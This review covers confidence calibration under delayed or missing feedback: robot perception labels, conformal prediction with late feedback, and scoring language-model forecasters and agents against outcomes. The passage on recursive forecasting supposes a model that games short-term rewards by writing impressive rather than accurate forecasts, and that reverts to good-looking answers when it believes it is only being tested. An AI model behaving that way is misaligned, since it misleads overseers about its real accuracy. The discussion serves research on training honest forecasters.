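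In *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Supervised Learning of Spatial Perception Tasks* (Nava, Paolillo and colleagues, 2021), a network predicts where an object is relative to the robot. The labels come from a detector that recognises the object only now and then, for instance when a marker on a mug is facing the camera. The robot's record of its movement then gives the object's position at other times. The "uncertainty" in the title is the uncertainty in these labels, and the network doesn't estimate how uncertain its own predictions are.

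Errors in that record build up as the robot drives, so the software generates 50 paths the robot might have taken, given the known errors of its wheel sensors, and averages the training error over all of them. It also trains the network to make its predictions agree with each other. If the network places an object 1.5 metres ahead and the robot drives 1 metre towards it, the next prediction should be 0.5 metres. The training also relies on the occasional detections, which come from outside the network, because predictions can agree with each other and still be uninformative, like those of the forecaster who says 50% every day.

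In one test, a robot had to locate its docking station from camera images. Using the two techniques together reduced the position error from 62.8 to 35.2 millimetres. Modelling the uncertain path without the agreement rule raised the error to 73.5 millimetres, although it improved the estimated direction. The test used only four positions, so these differences may be partly due to chance. The network outputs a single position with no margin of error, so there is no stated uncertainty to calibrate.

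*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) trains a network to predict perception errors. Its main example is a program that works out a robot's position and builds a map by following small visual features, such as corners, from one camera image to the next. Some features are misleading. For example, a corner of the robot's own shadow moves with the robot, so a program that treats it as part of the ground will misjudge how far the robot has driven.

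For each part of an image, the network predicts the error in the positions of the features there. Once later images have shown a feature from several camera positions, the program can better estimate where the feature is in space and how the camera moved. It can then calculate where the feature should have appeared in the original image. The error is the distance between that point and where the feature did appear.

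This works only if later estimates are better than early ones. If most of the features in view lie on the robot's shadow, the later estimate may be just as wrong. Rabiee and Biswas reduced this risk by checking the camera's estimate of movement against a lidar's. The network learned to treat shadows, reflections, glare and pedestrians as unreliable without being given a list of things to watch for.

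The program then gave less weight to the features it expected to be wrong. On a university campus, the average distance between failures rose from 357 to 621 metres. On a standard set of road recordings with few difficult scenes, the results barely changed. In two of the simulated drives, the program failed more often than before because it rejected unreliable features during fast turns and had too few others to replace them.

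Rabiee and Biswas tested the predicted errors by sorting the features by predicted reliability and checking whether those ranked most reliable had smaller errors. This is again a test of discrimination. They came closer to measuring calibration in another experiment, where a network predicted when a depth-estimating program would be wrong by more than a metre. Their method scored better than two standard ones on negative log-likelihood, which is normally a proper scoring rule. But the reported values are below zero, which is impossible for the usual version of this score on yes-or-no predictions. They may have calculated it on the size of the depth error instead. They report no ECE or other direct comparison of stated probabilities with observed frequencies.

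A network that predicts another network's errors from the same image might make the same mistakes. Rabiee and Biswas reply that its task is easier, because it only has to recognise that an image is too dark for a good estimate, not estimate the distance to a wall in it. This is a reasonable answer for dark or blurred images, but it is less convincing for an unfamiliar object in good light, where nothing about the image itself suggests a problem.

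### From perception errors to the risk of a route

A perception error matters mainly if it leads to a failure, such as a collision. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) uses predicted perception errors to estimate the probability that a robot will fail on each stretch of a route. The robot then weighs that risk against travel time when it chooses a route. It also learns from actual failures, which it registers when a person or a supervising sensor intervenes. In the paper's experiments, this method reduced navigation failures by more than 80% compared with planners that learned only from where the robot had failed before.

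Each time the robot drives along a stretch, it updates its estimate with Bayes' rule, treating the new images as independent evidence. In terms of log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the rule is

new estimate = previous estimate + what the images suggest − starting estimate.

Suppose the robot starts with a 1% risk of failure and the images suggest 10% on every pass. Its estimate will be 10% after the first pass, 55% after the second and 93% after the third. That would be correct if each pass provided independent evidence. But if the images show the same puddle each time, the robot learns little after the first pass, and its estimate should stay near 10%.

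### Checking a match against the whole route

Lajoie and Beltrame (2023) measured calibration in *Self-Supervised Domain Calibration and Uncertainty Estimation for Place Recognition*. Their system has to recognise when a robot has returned to a place, which is difficult when two corridors look alike. It predicts how uncertain each match between two images is.

The later evidence is the shape of the whole route. Each match implies that the robot was in the same place at two different times. The software combines the matches with the robot's record of its movement and looks for the route that fits best. A false match would require the route to bend in a way that contradicts the other evidence, so the software can identify it as an error. The network judges matches by appearance, but this check uses geometry, so it can catch a false match between two corridors that look alike.

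The check can only test matches that the network proposed. The software can also use two images of the same place as an example of a non-match, if different light leaves them with too few common features to calculate how the camera moved between them.

Lajoie and Beltrame trained their networks on a single drive and tested them on four others for which the true positions were known. The ECE was between 0.125 and 0.367, depending on the drive and the network. When they used the similarity of the two images as the measure of confidence instead, it was between 0.769 and 0.949. This is a large improvement, but over a weak alternative, since nobody designed the similarity score as a probability. Even in the best case, the stated confidence was off by an average of 12.5 percentage points. (The "calibration" in the paper's title refers to adapting the network to new surroundings.)

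They also found that training for good uncertainty estimates improved the matches less than ordinary training did, so they suggest running two networks, one to recognise places and a smaller one to estimate uncertainty.

### Terrain risk and the limits of the vehicle

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) applies near-to-far labelling to fast off-road driving. The vehicle keeps a map of the 100 by 100 metres around it, divided into cells 40 centimetres wide, but bushes and slopes hide much of the ground. After the drive, software builds a fuller map for each moment by adding everything the sensors recorded about the same area before and after it. A network then learns to predict the fuller map from the partial one. The training leaves out any cell that the vehicle never saw from within 10 metres, because measurements from further away are too unreliable to use as labels.

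The same network learns about risk from the routes of expert drivers. It assigns each cell a penalty, and training adjusts the penalties until the route with the lowest total penalty resembles the expert's. It also predicts a probability distribution over the speeds at which the vehicle can safely cross each cell. In real-world tests, predicting the hidden parts of the map and taking the uncertainty into account reduced navigation errors by 80% and increased speeds by 5%.

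Labels like these are limited by the vehicle and driver that produced them. A cell's speed label is the speed at which the expert crossed it. If the expert drove at 5 metres per second, the label is 5 whether the ground would have allowed 10 or the expert was lucky to get across at all. The training also includes some examples of ground that nobody drove on, with the safe speed set to zero as a cautious assumption.

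A risk estimate can be well calibrated for the vehicle that collected the labels and wrong for another. A log that stops a small robot might barely shake a truck, so a truck trained on the robot's labels would be too cautious, and a robot trained on the truck's labels would get stuck. Triest and colleagues note that methods relying on data from one particular robot are hard to transfer to others. Even the infrared robot's labels have this limitation, because "obstacle" means that its own sensors would react at that point, and the distance at which they react depends on the obstacle's colour.

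### Confidence as feedback in people

People can also get better at recognising things without being told whether they were right. In *Mesolimbic Confidence Signals Guide Perceptual Learning in the Absence of External Feedback*, Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016) propose that a person's own confidence replaces the missing feedback. They scanned volunteers' brains while the volunteers made visual judgments and rated their confidence in each one. In their model, learning depends on the difference between how confident a person is and how confident they expected to be, much as learning from rewards depends on the difference between the actual and the expected reward. Activity in brain areas involved in reward rose and fell with this difference, and the strength of the effect predicted how much each volunteer improved. But the signal is the same whether the confidence is justified or misplaced,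 so a person who is confidently wrong would learn to repeat the mistake.

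## Correcting error margins when feedback arrives late

Once a system has matched its early predictions to its later judgments, it can use the pairs to correct the uncertainty it states. The simplest correction multiplies every stated variance by the same number. More general methods fit a separate correction for each distance, or keep adjusting the margins while the system runs. All of these methods rely on old information because a car, for example, can't check a three-second forecast until three seconds have passed.

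### Checking a tracker against its next measurement

A tracking filter is a program that follows a moving object, predicts the next measurement of its position and states how uncertain that prediction is. Engineers check the stated uncertainty with the normalized innovation squared. The innovation is the difference between the new measurement and the prediction, and in one dimension the test calculates

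(measurement − prediction)² / stated variance.

In two dimensions, the difference is a vector ν, the stated uncertainty is a matrix S, and the formula becomes νᵀS⁻¹ν. If the stated uncertainty is right, each dimension contributes 1 on average, so νᵀS⁻¹ν should average 2.

Suppose a car tracks pedestrians in two dimensions and its average normalized squared error is 6 instead of the expected 2. Unless its predictions are consistently off in one direction, the stated variance is about three times too small. The car can multiply the variance by three, which makes its margins about 1.7 times as wide. Without this correction, if the errors are normally distributed, a region that should contain 95% of the measurements contains only 63%.

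With few measurements, a correct filter's average can differ noticeably from 2 by chance. Over 100 independent measurements, it will usually fall between 1.6 and 2.4. An average of 2 can also result from errors that cancel, for example if the average is 1 for pedestrians who walk straight on and 3 for those who turn.

The test compares predictions with noisy measurements, so the stated variance has to cover both the tracker's error and the sensor's noise. Suppose each is assumed to have a variance of 1 square metre along each axis, for a total of 2. An average of 6 means that the total is actually 6. If the sensor variance is 1 as assumed, the tracker's variance is 5, or five times the stated value. But the result would be the same if the tracker's variance were 1 and the sensor's were 5, and the test can't distinguish between these cases.

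It also misses a constant sensor error. If the camera places everyone half a metre too far left, the tracker's predictions will be off by the same amount, and the average can still be 2. Engineers have a matching test that uses true positions, but they usually know these only in simulation or from a separate, more accurate instrument.

### A separate correction for each distance

If a system is badly calibrated at long range but nearly right close up, developers can fit a separate recalibration map for each distance, or for each lead time (the time between a forecast and the event it predicts). At 80 metres, 420 of the 1,000 shapes that the car gave a 30% chance of being a pedestrian were pedestrians. If only 320 of another 1,000 shapes with the same estimate at 40 metres were pedestrians, a single map would change 30% to 37% and be wrong at both distances, as one was at dusk and noon. Separate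 maps would change it to 42% at 80 metres and 32% at 40 metres.

To fit the maps, developers sort the matched pairs by the distance at which the car made the early prediction. Within each band of distances, they compare the stated probabilities with the average later judgment. A lookup table works well if there are many pairs. But with 5,000 pairs spread across ten distances and ten levels of probability, each entry is based on only 50 pairs. If the true share is 42%, an entry based on 50 yes-or-no outcomes will typically be off by about 7 points, more than half of the 12-point error it is meant to correct. A smooth curve with two parameters is safer when there are so few pairs per entry.

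Some pairs in the log may also not be independent. If a shape appears in 30 successive camera frames, it produces 30 pairs that all concern the same pedestrian. Developers should therefore fit the maps on some shapes and test them on others.

Calibration maps for longer lead times are always more out of date. For a car the difference is a few seconds, but an agent that forecasts the results of month-long projects has to use a map that is at least a month old.

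### Adjusting the margin after every forecast

Past errors can also set the width of a margin directly. Suppose the car predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and it has recorded how far off its last 99 predictions were. It can use the 90th smallest of those errors as its margin. When the next error is ranked with those 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest and therefore within the margin.

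Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. Its coverage is the share of cases in which the margin contains the true value. The method works with any predictor, because a bad one gets wide margins. But it assumes that the errors were equally likely to come in any order, which is no longer true if, for example, it starts to rain and the errors grow.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped that assumption. Their method adjusts a level α(t), the share of past errors that the system leaves outside its margin. At a level of 0.1 the margin is the 90th percentile of past errors, and at 0.05 it is the 95th. After each forecast resolves, the level changes to

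α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss).

Here α is the target miss rate, "miss" is 1 if the truth fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.1, a step size of 0.02 and a starting level of 0.1, a miss lowers the level to 0.082, which widens the next margin, while a hit raises it to 0.102, which narrows the next margin slightly. One miss cancels nine hits, so the level stays steady in the long run only if one forecast in ten misses.

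The method guarantees the right miss rate because the level can't run away. If it falls below zero, the system uses an unlimited margin, which can't miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the system uses an empty set, which always misses, and the level falls. The level's total change is γ times the sum of all the differences between α and "miss", so a limit on the level is also a limit on that sum. For a starting level of 0.1, the actual miss rate after T forecasts is within

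(0.9 + γ)/(γT)

of the target. With a step size of 0.02, that is 46/T, or 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and about half a point after 10,000. This holds for any sequence of data whatsoever.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock price volatility, with a target of 10% misses. During the 2008 financial crisis, a version with a fixed level failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version kept its coverage near 90%. Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks in their main comparison because the fixed version did badly on them, but the adaptive version did well on all 12 stocks they examined. They used a step size of 0.005. With a larger step, the margins adjust faster to changes but are less stable.

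If a system scores its error margins against its own later judgments, the guarantee applies only to those judgments. For example, a car's margins could contain its later estimate of a pedestrian's position 90% of the time but contain the pedestrian's actual position less often.

### Overshoot

The update rule assumes that each forecast resolves before the next one. Suppose feedback arrives ten steps late and the pedestrians around the car start to run. The car will make ten forecasts with the old margin before it learns that the first one missed. If all ten miss and the car applies the results together, the level falls from 0.1 to −0.08. The margin then becomes unlimited, so the car has to assume that a pedestrian could be anywhere and can't treat any path as safe.

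This is overshoot. Two or three corrections might have been enough, but the other misses came in before the car could try the wider margin. Recovery is slow because each hit raises the level by only 0.002, so it takes 40 hits to get back to zero and another 50 to reach 0.1.

Six misses in a row would push the level below zero even with immediate feedback, but the margin would widen after each miss, making such a run less likely. A smaller step size also helps. With a step size of 0.005, ten late misses lower the level only to 0.055, but the margins adapt more slowly to every change.

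El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version that avoids this pile-up. With a delay of ten steps, it in effect keeps ten levels and uses them in turn. Each result updates only the level that set the margin for that forecast. Ten misses then lower the ten levels to 0.082 each, so none goes below zero. But each level gets only a tenth of the results, so the guarantee is ten times weaker, allowing a gap of 460/T instead of 46/T.

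Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, give a bound for the version that applies every result on arrival and adjusts the margin itself instead of the percentile. With comparable settings, the allowed gap is only about 60/T, so the version that can overshoot has the stronger guarantee. This is because an unlimited margin counts as a hit, so overshoot makes the margins useless for a while but doesn't cause misses.

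### Steering around a flying frisbee

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, used adaptive margins to steer a simulated drone around a frisbee. Twenty times a second, the drone predicts where the frisbee will be at each of the next ten steps, up to half a second ahead. It can check each forecast only once the predicted moment arrives, so at every step it compares the frisbee's current position with the forecasts it made for that moment one to ten steps earlier. Each comparison updates the margin for that lead time, so forecasts further ahead can have wider margins. The planner then adds the margin to the required safe distance and looks for a path that keeps the drone at least that far from every predicted position.

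Dixit and colleagues use physics to avoid unlimited margins. A frisbee can accelerate only so much in one step, which limits how wrong a forecast can be.

The paper's guarantee covers only forecasts one step ahead, or a twentieth of a second. It applies to the average over time, and only if the planner finds a path at every step. For longer lead times, the method assumes that current forecasts have errors like those of forecasts that have just resolved. The paper acknowledges that this isn't strictly true, but treats the resolved errors as a good guide.

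The researchers simulated 1,000 throws for each target miss rate. With adaptive margins and a target of 2.5%, the planner found a path 83.8% of the time, and when it did, the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of cases. With margins from a standard tracking filter, the planner found a path 97.1% of the time, and the drone always avoided the frisbee. The adaptive margins let the drone pass the frisbee at about half the average distance, so it made smaller detours. Dixit and colleagues explain that the planner fails to find a path when the adaptive margins change suddenly because the step size is too large.

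### When late feedback is still useful

A pedestrian may swerve for only a second. If feedback that the car's error margin was too small arrives three seconds later, widening the margin won't help with that swerve and may only hinder the car afterwards.

El Halabi and Brandt studied this problem with simulated series of 7,000 forecast errors, a target miss rate of 10% and delays of 1 to 40 steps. They compared the delay with the "memory" of the errors, the time it takes for the correlation between an error and later ones to fall to about 37%. When the errors were independent, the delay made no difference, because past errors contained no information about the next one. Larger step sizes only made the margins worse, by up to 7% on a score that combines width with a penalty for misses.

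When each error resembled the one before it, adapting quickly helped as long as the delay was shorter than the memory. In the best case, the score fell from about 4.15 to 2.3 (lower is better), although coverage in such cases was only 83% to 86%. Once the delay was longer than the memory, the benefit disappeared and small step sizes usually worked best. The ratio of delay to memory predicted the results well for these errors, but much less well when the errors switched at random between two patterns. Developers would therefore need to know how their system's errors behave before choosing a step size.

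### When some feedback never arrives

A system may also be able to track only a few unresolved predictions at a time. Wang and Simeone's method for this case randomly chooses which predictions to track and for how long, and gives more weight to results the system was unlikely to receive. For example, if the system follows up one prediction in five, each result counts five times.

The method makes no assumptions about the data, but the system must know the maximum delay. The gap between the actual and target error rates shrinks roughly in proportion to

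(maximum delay / T)^(K/(K+1)),

where K is the number of predictions it can track at once. With delays of up to 100 steps and 10,000 predictions, this part of the bound is about 64 percentage points for K = 1 and 16 for K = 4. These are weak guarantees, but the method did better in experiments.

One experiment used a model that marks tumours in medical images, with a target of missing no more than 10% of the tumour area. Feedback arrived after 32 rounds on average. A simpler method that tracks only the most recent predictions needed K = 8 slots to reach the target, because feedback rarely arrived while a prediction was still being tracked. With K = 1, it missed almost all of the tumour area, because it began with empty markings and rarely received the feedback needed to correct them. Wang and Simeone's method got close to the target with fewer slots. With K = 32, its markings were as small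 as those of a system that tracked every prediction.

They also tested the method on answering questions, classifying images and choosing radio beams. All the delays were simulated, and the results depended on how they were simulated. In the image test, a version designed for independent delays had nearly twice the target error when long delays came in clusters. The version designed for the worst case stayed close to the target.

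The weighting works because the system chooses at random what to drop, whereas a car has no control over which pedestrians disappear behind a van. Suppose 600 of the car's 1,000 forecasts resolve and 60 of those miss. The miss rate among resolved forecasts is 10%, but the rate over all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6% to 46%, depending on the 400 that never resolved. Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, prove that the observed data can't determine the overall rate without further assumptions. Their long-run guarantee requires feedback to go missing completely at random, so whether it is missing can't be linked to the outcome.

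Tu and Giesecke's method also learns from similar cases that have already resolved. In one test, it used US share prices to set margins for shares in Tokyo, where trading starts after the US market closes. When the update rule gives an unlimited margin, the method uses the largest error among the similar cases instead. This margin can be too small, so the guarantee also requires the similar cases to include large enough errors. Across four real data sets from finance, retail and electricity, the method had the highest coverage for the worst-covered series. The similar cases helped most when feedback was scarce.

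Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, go further and assume that the system learns the true answer only when it declines to predict and asks for it. The method could be used in a low-compute safety monitor that either judges a language model's input itself or passes it to a human. The system chooses at random when to ask, so the cases it asks about are representative of the rest. The fraction it asks about is 1 divided by the cube root of the total number of cases, which is 1% for a million cases. The upper bound on how far its expected coverage falls short of the chosen level shrinks at the same rate. The proof assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on what the system does.

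### Good average coverage, bad coverage in dangerous cases

The guarantee for adaptive conformal inference applies only to average coverage over time, so it can hold even when coverage is poor in the dangerous cases. Suppose 950 of 1,000 pedestrians keep walking along the pavement and 50 step into the road. If the car's margins miss all 50 who step out and 50 of the others, coverage is exactly the intended 90%, but it is zero for the people the car might hit. A system could also meet the target by using an unlimited margin nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the one for ordinary conformal prediction because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

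Misses can also cluster in time. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, coverage dropped after a sudden change in the errors, and generally dropped further with longer delays. A long calm period can hide such a drop in the overall average, so they also report coverage in the worst stretch of 100 or 250 forecasts.

Margins calibrated on true labels can still be too small if they are based on an average over the wrong cases. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) calibrated a robot's obstacle detector on rooms with known obstacles. When they set the margins using an average over rooms and robot positions, the rate of missed obstacles in simulation exceeded the limit at every setting they tried. One reason is that the robot's planner decides which positions it visits, and these can differ from the positions used for calibration. When they instead made the margin in each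 room large enough for the worst position, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the robot completed slightly fewer of its tasks.

Another approach is to use wider margins where they would improve a decision. Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, point out that long-run coverage doesn't determine the chance of a miss in any particular round. Their method chooses each prediction set by estimating the losses that would follow from acting on it, while keeping long-run coverage at the target. On four data sets, it led to lower average losses than the other methods they tested. But the loss estimates can be wrong in the cases that matter.

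The car could also keep a separate level for pedestrians who are about to step into the road, if it could recognise them in time. But with 50 such cases and a step size of 0.02, the guarantee would only keep the miss rate for this group within 92 percentage points of the target.

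## Language models and agents scored on their earlier confidence

Language models can state probabilities in words, so developers can score their confidence much as they would score a self-driving car's. A model might estimate the chance that an event will happen, that its answer is right, or that it will finish a task. When the outcome is slow to arrive or unavailable, developers can compare the estimate with the model's later forecasts, or check whether the model gives the same answer twice.

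### Forecasts scored against events

News events make good tests because a forecaster usually can't influence them. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about news events in areas such as politics, economics and company decisions.

Waiting for each event would have made training very slow, so they used past events. For each question, they chose a cutoff date and gave the model only news articles published by then. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read articles from after the cutoff and decided whether the event had happened, without seeing the forecasts.

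Later information can still leak in through articles with the wrong date, so the researchers left out any whose date was missing or unclear. The model could also recall an event's result from its original training data instead of forecasting it, a risk that *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) also points out. To avoid this, the researchers used only training events that happened after Qwen3's knowledge cutoff.

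The reward was the log score, another proper scoring rule. If the model gives an event a probability p, it receives ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. A 30% forecast scores −1.20 if the event happens and −0.36 if it doesn't, while a 1% forecast scores −4.61 if the event happens. The Brier penalty for a single forecast never exceeds 1, but the log score has no lower limit, so the researchers kept all forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

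The model wrote four chains of reasoning for each question, each ending in a forecast. Training then made a chain more likely if its forecast scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below. The original version of this technique, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. As *AlphaBet* (2026) notes, Bereket and Leskovec showed in 2025 that this division can make a model overconfident.

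For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model produces two forecasts, 70% and 90%. After the division, the forecast with the better score always gets +1 and the other −1, however far apart the scores are. The 90% forecast scores better whenever the event happens, so it gets 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and training pushes the model towards it. Without the division, the 90% forecast scores so much worse when the event doesn't happen that the 70% forecast does better on average. Turtel and colleagues left out the division.

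They tested the model on 293 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Training lowered its Brier score by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, and halved its ECE from 0.218 to 0.104. The untrained model was a weak starting point, since always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. But the trained model also did better than a version of Qwen3 with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered the Brier score only to 0.239.

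Gemini's verdicts are a weak point because its mistakes could favor one answer even if they are independent of the forecasts. Turtel and colleagues treat the mistakes as noise because Gemini never saw the forecasts. But if Gemini tended to answer "no" when an event got little coverage, the model would learn to give such events too low a probability. The researchers also discarded questions that Gemini couldn't resolve with high confidence, so the results may not apply to questions with less clear answers.

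The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, according to two reports. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* relies on human forecasts from 2024. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

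Developers can also correct a forecaster's probabilities without retraining it, which is useful when they can't access its parameters. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, trained a separate 1-billion-parameter model to read a question and a larger model's forecast and output a corrected probability. Because the smaller model reads the question, it can correct two 30% forecasts differently, unlike a lookup table that uses only the forecast.

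The small model learned from the outcomes of 7,824 questions and from human forecasts on them. The human forecasts helped it learn how firm a probability is, which is hard to learn from outcomes because a forecast of 60% gets the same score whether the forecaster is sure of the figure or thinks it could just as well be 40% or 80%. Where human forecasts were spread out, the model learned to treat the probability itself as uncertain. Its corrected forecasts were generally more accurate and better calibrated than those of models that other researchers had trained specifically for forecasting.

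### Confidence scored against task success

An agent usually learns the result of a task much sooner than a forecaster learns the result of an election. In Hathidara (2026), *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, an agent states at every step how likely its current attempt is to succeed in the end. When the attempt is over, each of those statements earns

1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the Brier score turned upside down, so it is also proper. Earlier methods had scored confidence on whether the current step was correct. But many different routes can lead to success, so it is often unclear whether a single step was correct.

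The labels require no extra runs, because this kind of training already runs each task several times. In the live experiments, the agent attempted each task six times. Its reward also included task success, a small bonus for stating its confidence in the right format, and a term meant to stop all its estimates from collapsing to 0 or 1.

In two of the four versions, that last term was 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is highest at 50%. With this term the reward is no longer proper, so an agent with a 5% chance of success would maximize its expected reward by stating about 18%. The two versions with this term ended with an ECE of about 0.115, while the other two, which instead rewarded differences between the agent's estimates, ended with about 0.054.

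Hathidara tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, in simulated environments for household tasks (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). In the first experiments, Hathidara trained it on recordings of earlier attempts. The AUC, which here measures how well confidence separates steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones, rose from about 0.5 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, 0.72 in TextWorld and 0.85 in WebShop. The 10% of steps with the highest confidence succeeded about 4.3 times as often as the average step.

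Part of this came from the length of the attempts. Long attempts usually fail, so even a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached an AUC of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After Hathidara controlled for these two factors, the trained agent's AUC was 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, and the untrained agent's was close to chance. So training taught the agent something about its chances of success, but less than it first appeared.

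The choice of scoring rule made little difference in this test. Six kinds of confidence reward, including an improper one based on the average absolute difference, gave AUCs between 0.82 and 0.88 on the shopping tasks. This similarity is less surprising because AUC measures only discrimination and can miss the distorted probabilities that an improper score encourages.

In live training on the household tasks, the agent's ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and its Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Most of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054. Hathidara makes the same point and relies on measures of discrimination instead.

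Confidence estimates for early steps also improved, but by less. For the first three steps, the AUC rose from 0.69 before training to between 0.74 and 0.79 after. Of the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49% before training and 20% for early steps overall. The agent succeeded at about as many tasks as before training.

The agent had learned which tasks it tends to fail. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent's first estimate was exactly 50% every time. After training, its first estimate separated easier tasks from harder ones. But when it made several attempts at the same task, it was no better than before at telling which would succeed. A developer could use such an agent to decide which tasks to pass to a person, but not when to abandon an attempt. On the text adventures, it did get better at telling good attempts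 from bad ones in the first few steps. On the shopping tasks, the live agent succeeded too rarely to give a clear result. Each version was trained only once on the household tasks, so small differences between versions mean little.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, left the agent unchanged and fitted a simple formula to the records of its attempts. The formula uses 48 features of the probabilities the agent assigned to its own words as it worked, such as how much they varied within a step and whether they rose or fell between steps. On a set of very hard questions, the formula's ECE was 0.031, compared with 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence. The AUC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so nearly all of the improvement came from a more realistic overall level of confidence.

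A Gemini model decided which attempts had succeeded, so even these outcomes depended on a model's judgment. In a check, it agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. If its mistakes were mostly in one direction, they could shift the measured success rate by more than the remaining calibration error of 3 points.

### A chain of monthly forecasts

In April 2026 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal for questions that take too long to resolve for training to wait. It concerns models that pursue only rewards they receive soon after answering. If a question resolves in three months, training has to reward the answer for how good it looks now. A model could then learn to write impressive long-range forecasts instead of accurate ones, even if it was capable of both.

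The proposal replaces one long forecast with a chain of short ones. For an election on 7 November, it works as follows:

- On 7 August, the model predicts what it will say on 7 September.
- On 7 September, it predicts what it will say on 7 October. Developers score the August answer against this one.
- On 7 October, it forecasts the election itself, and developers score the September answer against that forecast.
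- On 7 November, they score the October forecast against the result.

The model therefore receives a reward for each answer within a month. This closely resembles temporal-difference learning, but Arun assumes that the model can already predict well and tries to give it a reason to do so. The argument works backwards from the election. In October the model does best by forecasting the result accurately, so in September it does best by predicting that accurate forecast, and the same applies in August. If the model could foresee a mistake in its next answer, its later self would have an incentive to avoid it, provided the later self could spot it too.

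The chain therefore depends on the final outcome. As Arun points out, without that outcome the model could give any answers as long as they agreed with each other.

A bias can grow along the chain. Suppose the model cares about its score but also slightly prefers optimistic answers, and knows that its later selves will too. If the election is really even, it might say 52% in October. In September it would expect that 52% and add another 2 points, and in August it would reach 56%. Arun shows that such a preference adds up steadily if the model expects a Brier score, but compounds exponentially if it expects a log score. This matters most for small risks. If each step raised an estimate of 1% by a tenth of its value, twelve monthly steps would bring it to about 3%. Other errors enter only once. If the model doesn't know much about elections, its October forecast will be poor, but a longer chain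 won't make it worse.

Arun expects training to remove the growing kind of bias, because each step produces a visible error. The August answer of 56% differs from the September answer of 54%, so the model loses reward. This works well for the August and September answers. The October forecast is harder to correct, because the only thing to compare it with is who won. Even with 625 such elections, the share of wins would typically differ from the true chance by 2 points through luck alone, which is as large as the bias. Until training corrects the October forecast, correcting the earlier answers only brings all three to 52%.

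*Recursive forecasting* proposes a method but reports no experiments, so nobody knows how quickly training would remove such biases. The method also requires the model to believe that developers will really score it this way. If the model thinks it is only taking a test, it may go back to giving answers that look good.

### Agreement among a model's own answers

A model can also answer the same question several times. An answer's self-consistency is the share of the model's answers that match it. Correct answers tend to have higher self-consistency, so several methods use it as a training target in place of correctness.

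*Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had each model answer a question many times, then asked it whether each answer was correct. The probability the model gave to the word "Yes" was its confidence in that response. The training target for an answer was the total confidence of the responses that gave it, divided by the total confidence of all responses. If five of eight responses give 12, with a confidence of 0.9 each, and three give 15, with 0.5 each, the unweighted share for 12 is 62.5% and the weighted share is 4.5/6, or 75%. The model then learned to produce the weighted share from a single response, without generating the other seven.

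Across three models and six sets of questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell in all 18 cases, but unevenly. For Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school maths problems, it fell from 13.7 to 3.8 percentage points. For a small DeepSeek model on the same problems, it fell only from 46.7 to 40.0, and discrimination, measured by AUC, dropped from 0.64 to 0.56. The largest improvements came from Qwen2.5-7B. It got 89% of these maths problems right but started with an ECE of 87 points, which is possible only if it gave almost no confidence to mostly correct answers, so this starting point was easy to beat. Discrimination got worse in five of the 18 cases.

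Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found that two answers to each question are enough to correct a model's confidence. One match or mismatch gives little information about a single question, but averaging over many questions gives a good estimate of self-consistency. Suppose a model has a raw confidence of about 90% on 1,000 questions, and its second answer matches the first on 700 of them. The average self-consistency for that group is about 70%, so the method would lower the confidence from 90% to 70%. After this correction is fitted, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

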